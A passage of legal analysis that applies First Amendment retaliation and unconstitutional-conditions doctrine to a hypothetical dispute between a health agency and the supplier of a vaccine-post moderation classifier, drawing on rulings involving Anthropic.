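Suppose a health agency buys a model that sorts public posts about vaccines into rumours and personal accounts so its staff can study them. The supplier's written policy treats first-hand stories of side effects as personal accounts, but the agency wants the model to label those stories as misinformation.

The agency may refuse to buy the model and choose one that follows the agency's own definition. Lin and Katsas would both allow this, since neither thought the First Amendment requires the government to keep a supplier whose product it does not want. Under *Umbehr*, however, the agency could not end an existing contract to punish the supplier for its public opinions, unless the agency's interests as a customer outweighed the supplier's right to express them.

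The government may also demand new labels in the version it is buying. Demanding them in the version the supplier sells to platforms would probably be an unconstitutional condition, as would a neutrality clause covering a supplier's public models.

If the supplier then publishes an article attacking the agency's definition, and the agency bans its contractors from using any of the supplier's products, the supplier has a claim for retaliation. Both courts would treat the article as protected speech and the ban as a serious penalty. The case would depend on the agency's motive. Earlier emails showing that the agency already disliked the labels would help the agency. A ban much wider than a dissatisfied customer needs would help the supplier.

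The D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 gives agencies another option. Every moderation model has its maker's restrictions built in, and some will conflict with what an official wants. An agency would struggle to argue that a tool for sorting vaccine posts endangers national security, but it could argue this more easily about a classifier that detects foreign propaganda.

Neither court decided whether the restrictions inside a model are speech. Lin based her ruling on what Anthropic and Amodei had said in public, and did not decide the company's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination. Her ruling would give less support to a supplier that quietly builds its values into a classifier and never criticises the government, if an agency punished it for those values.
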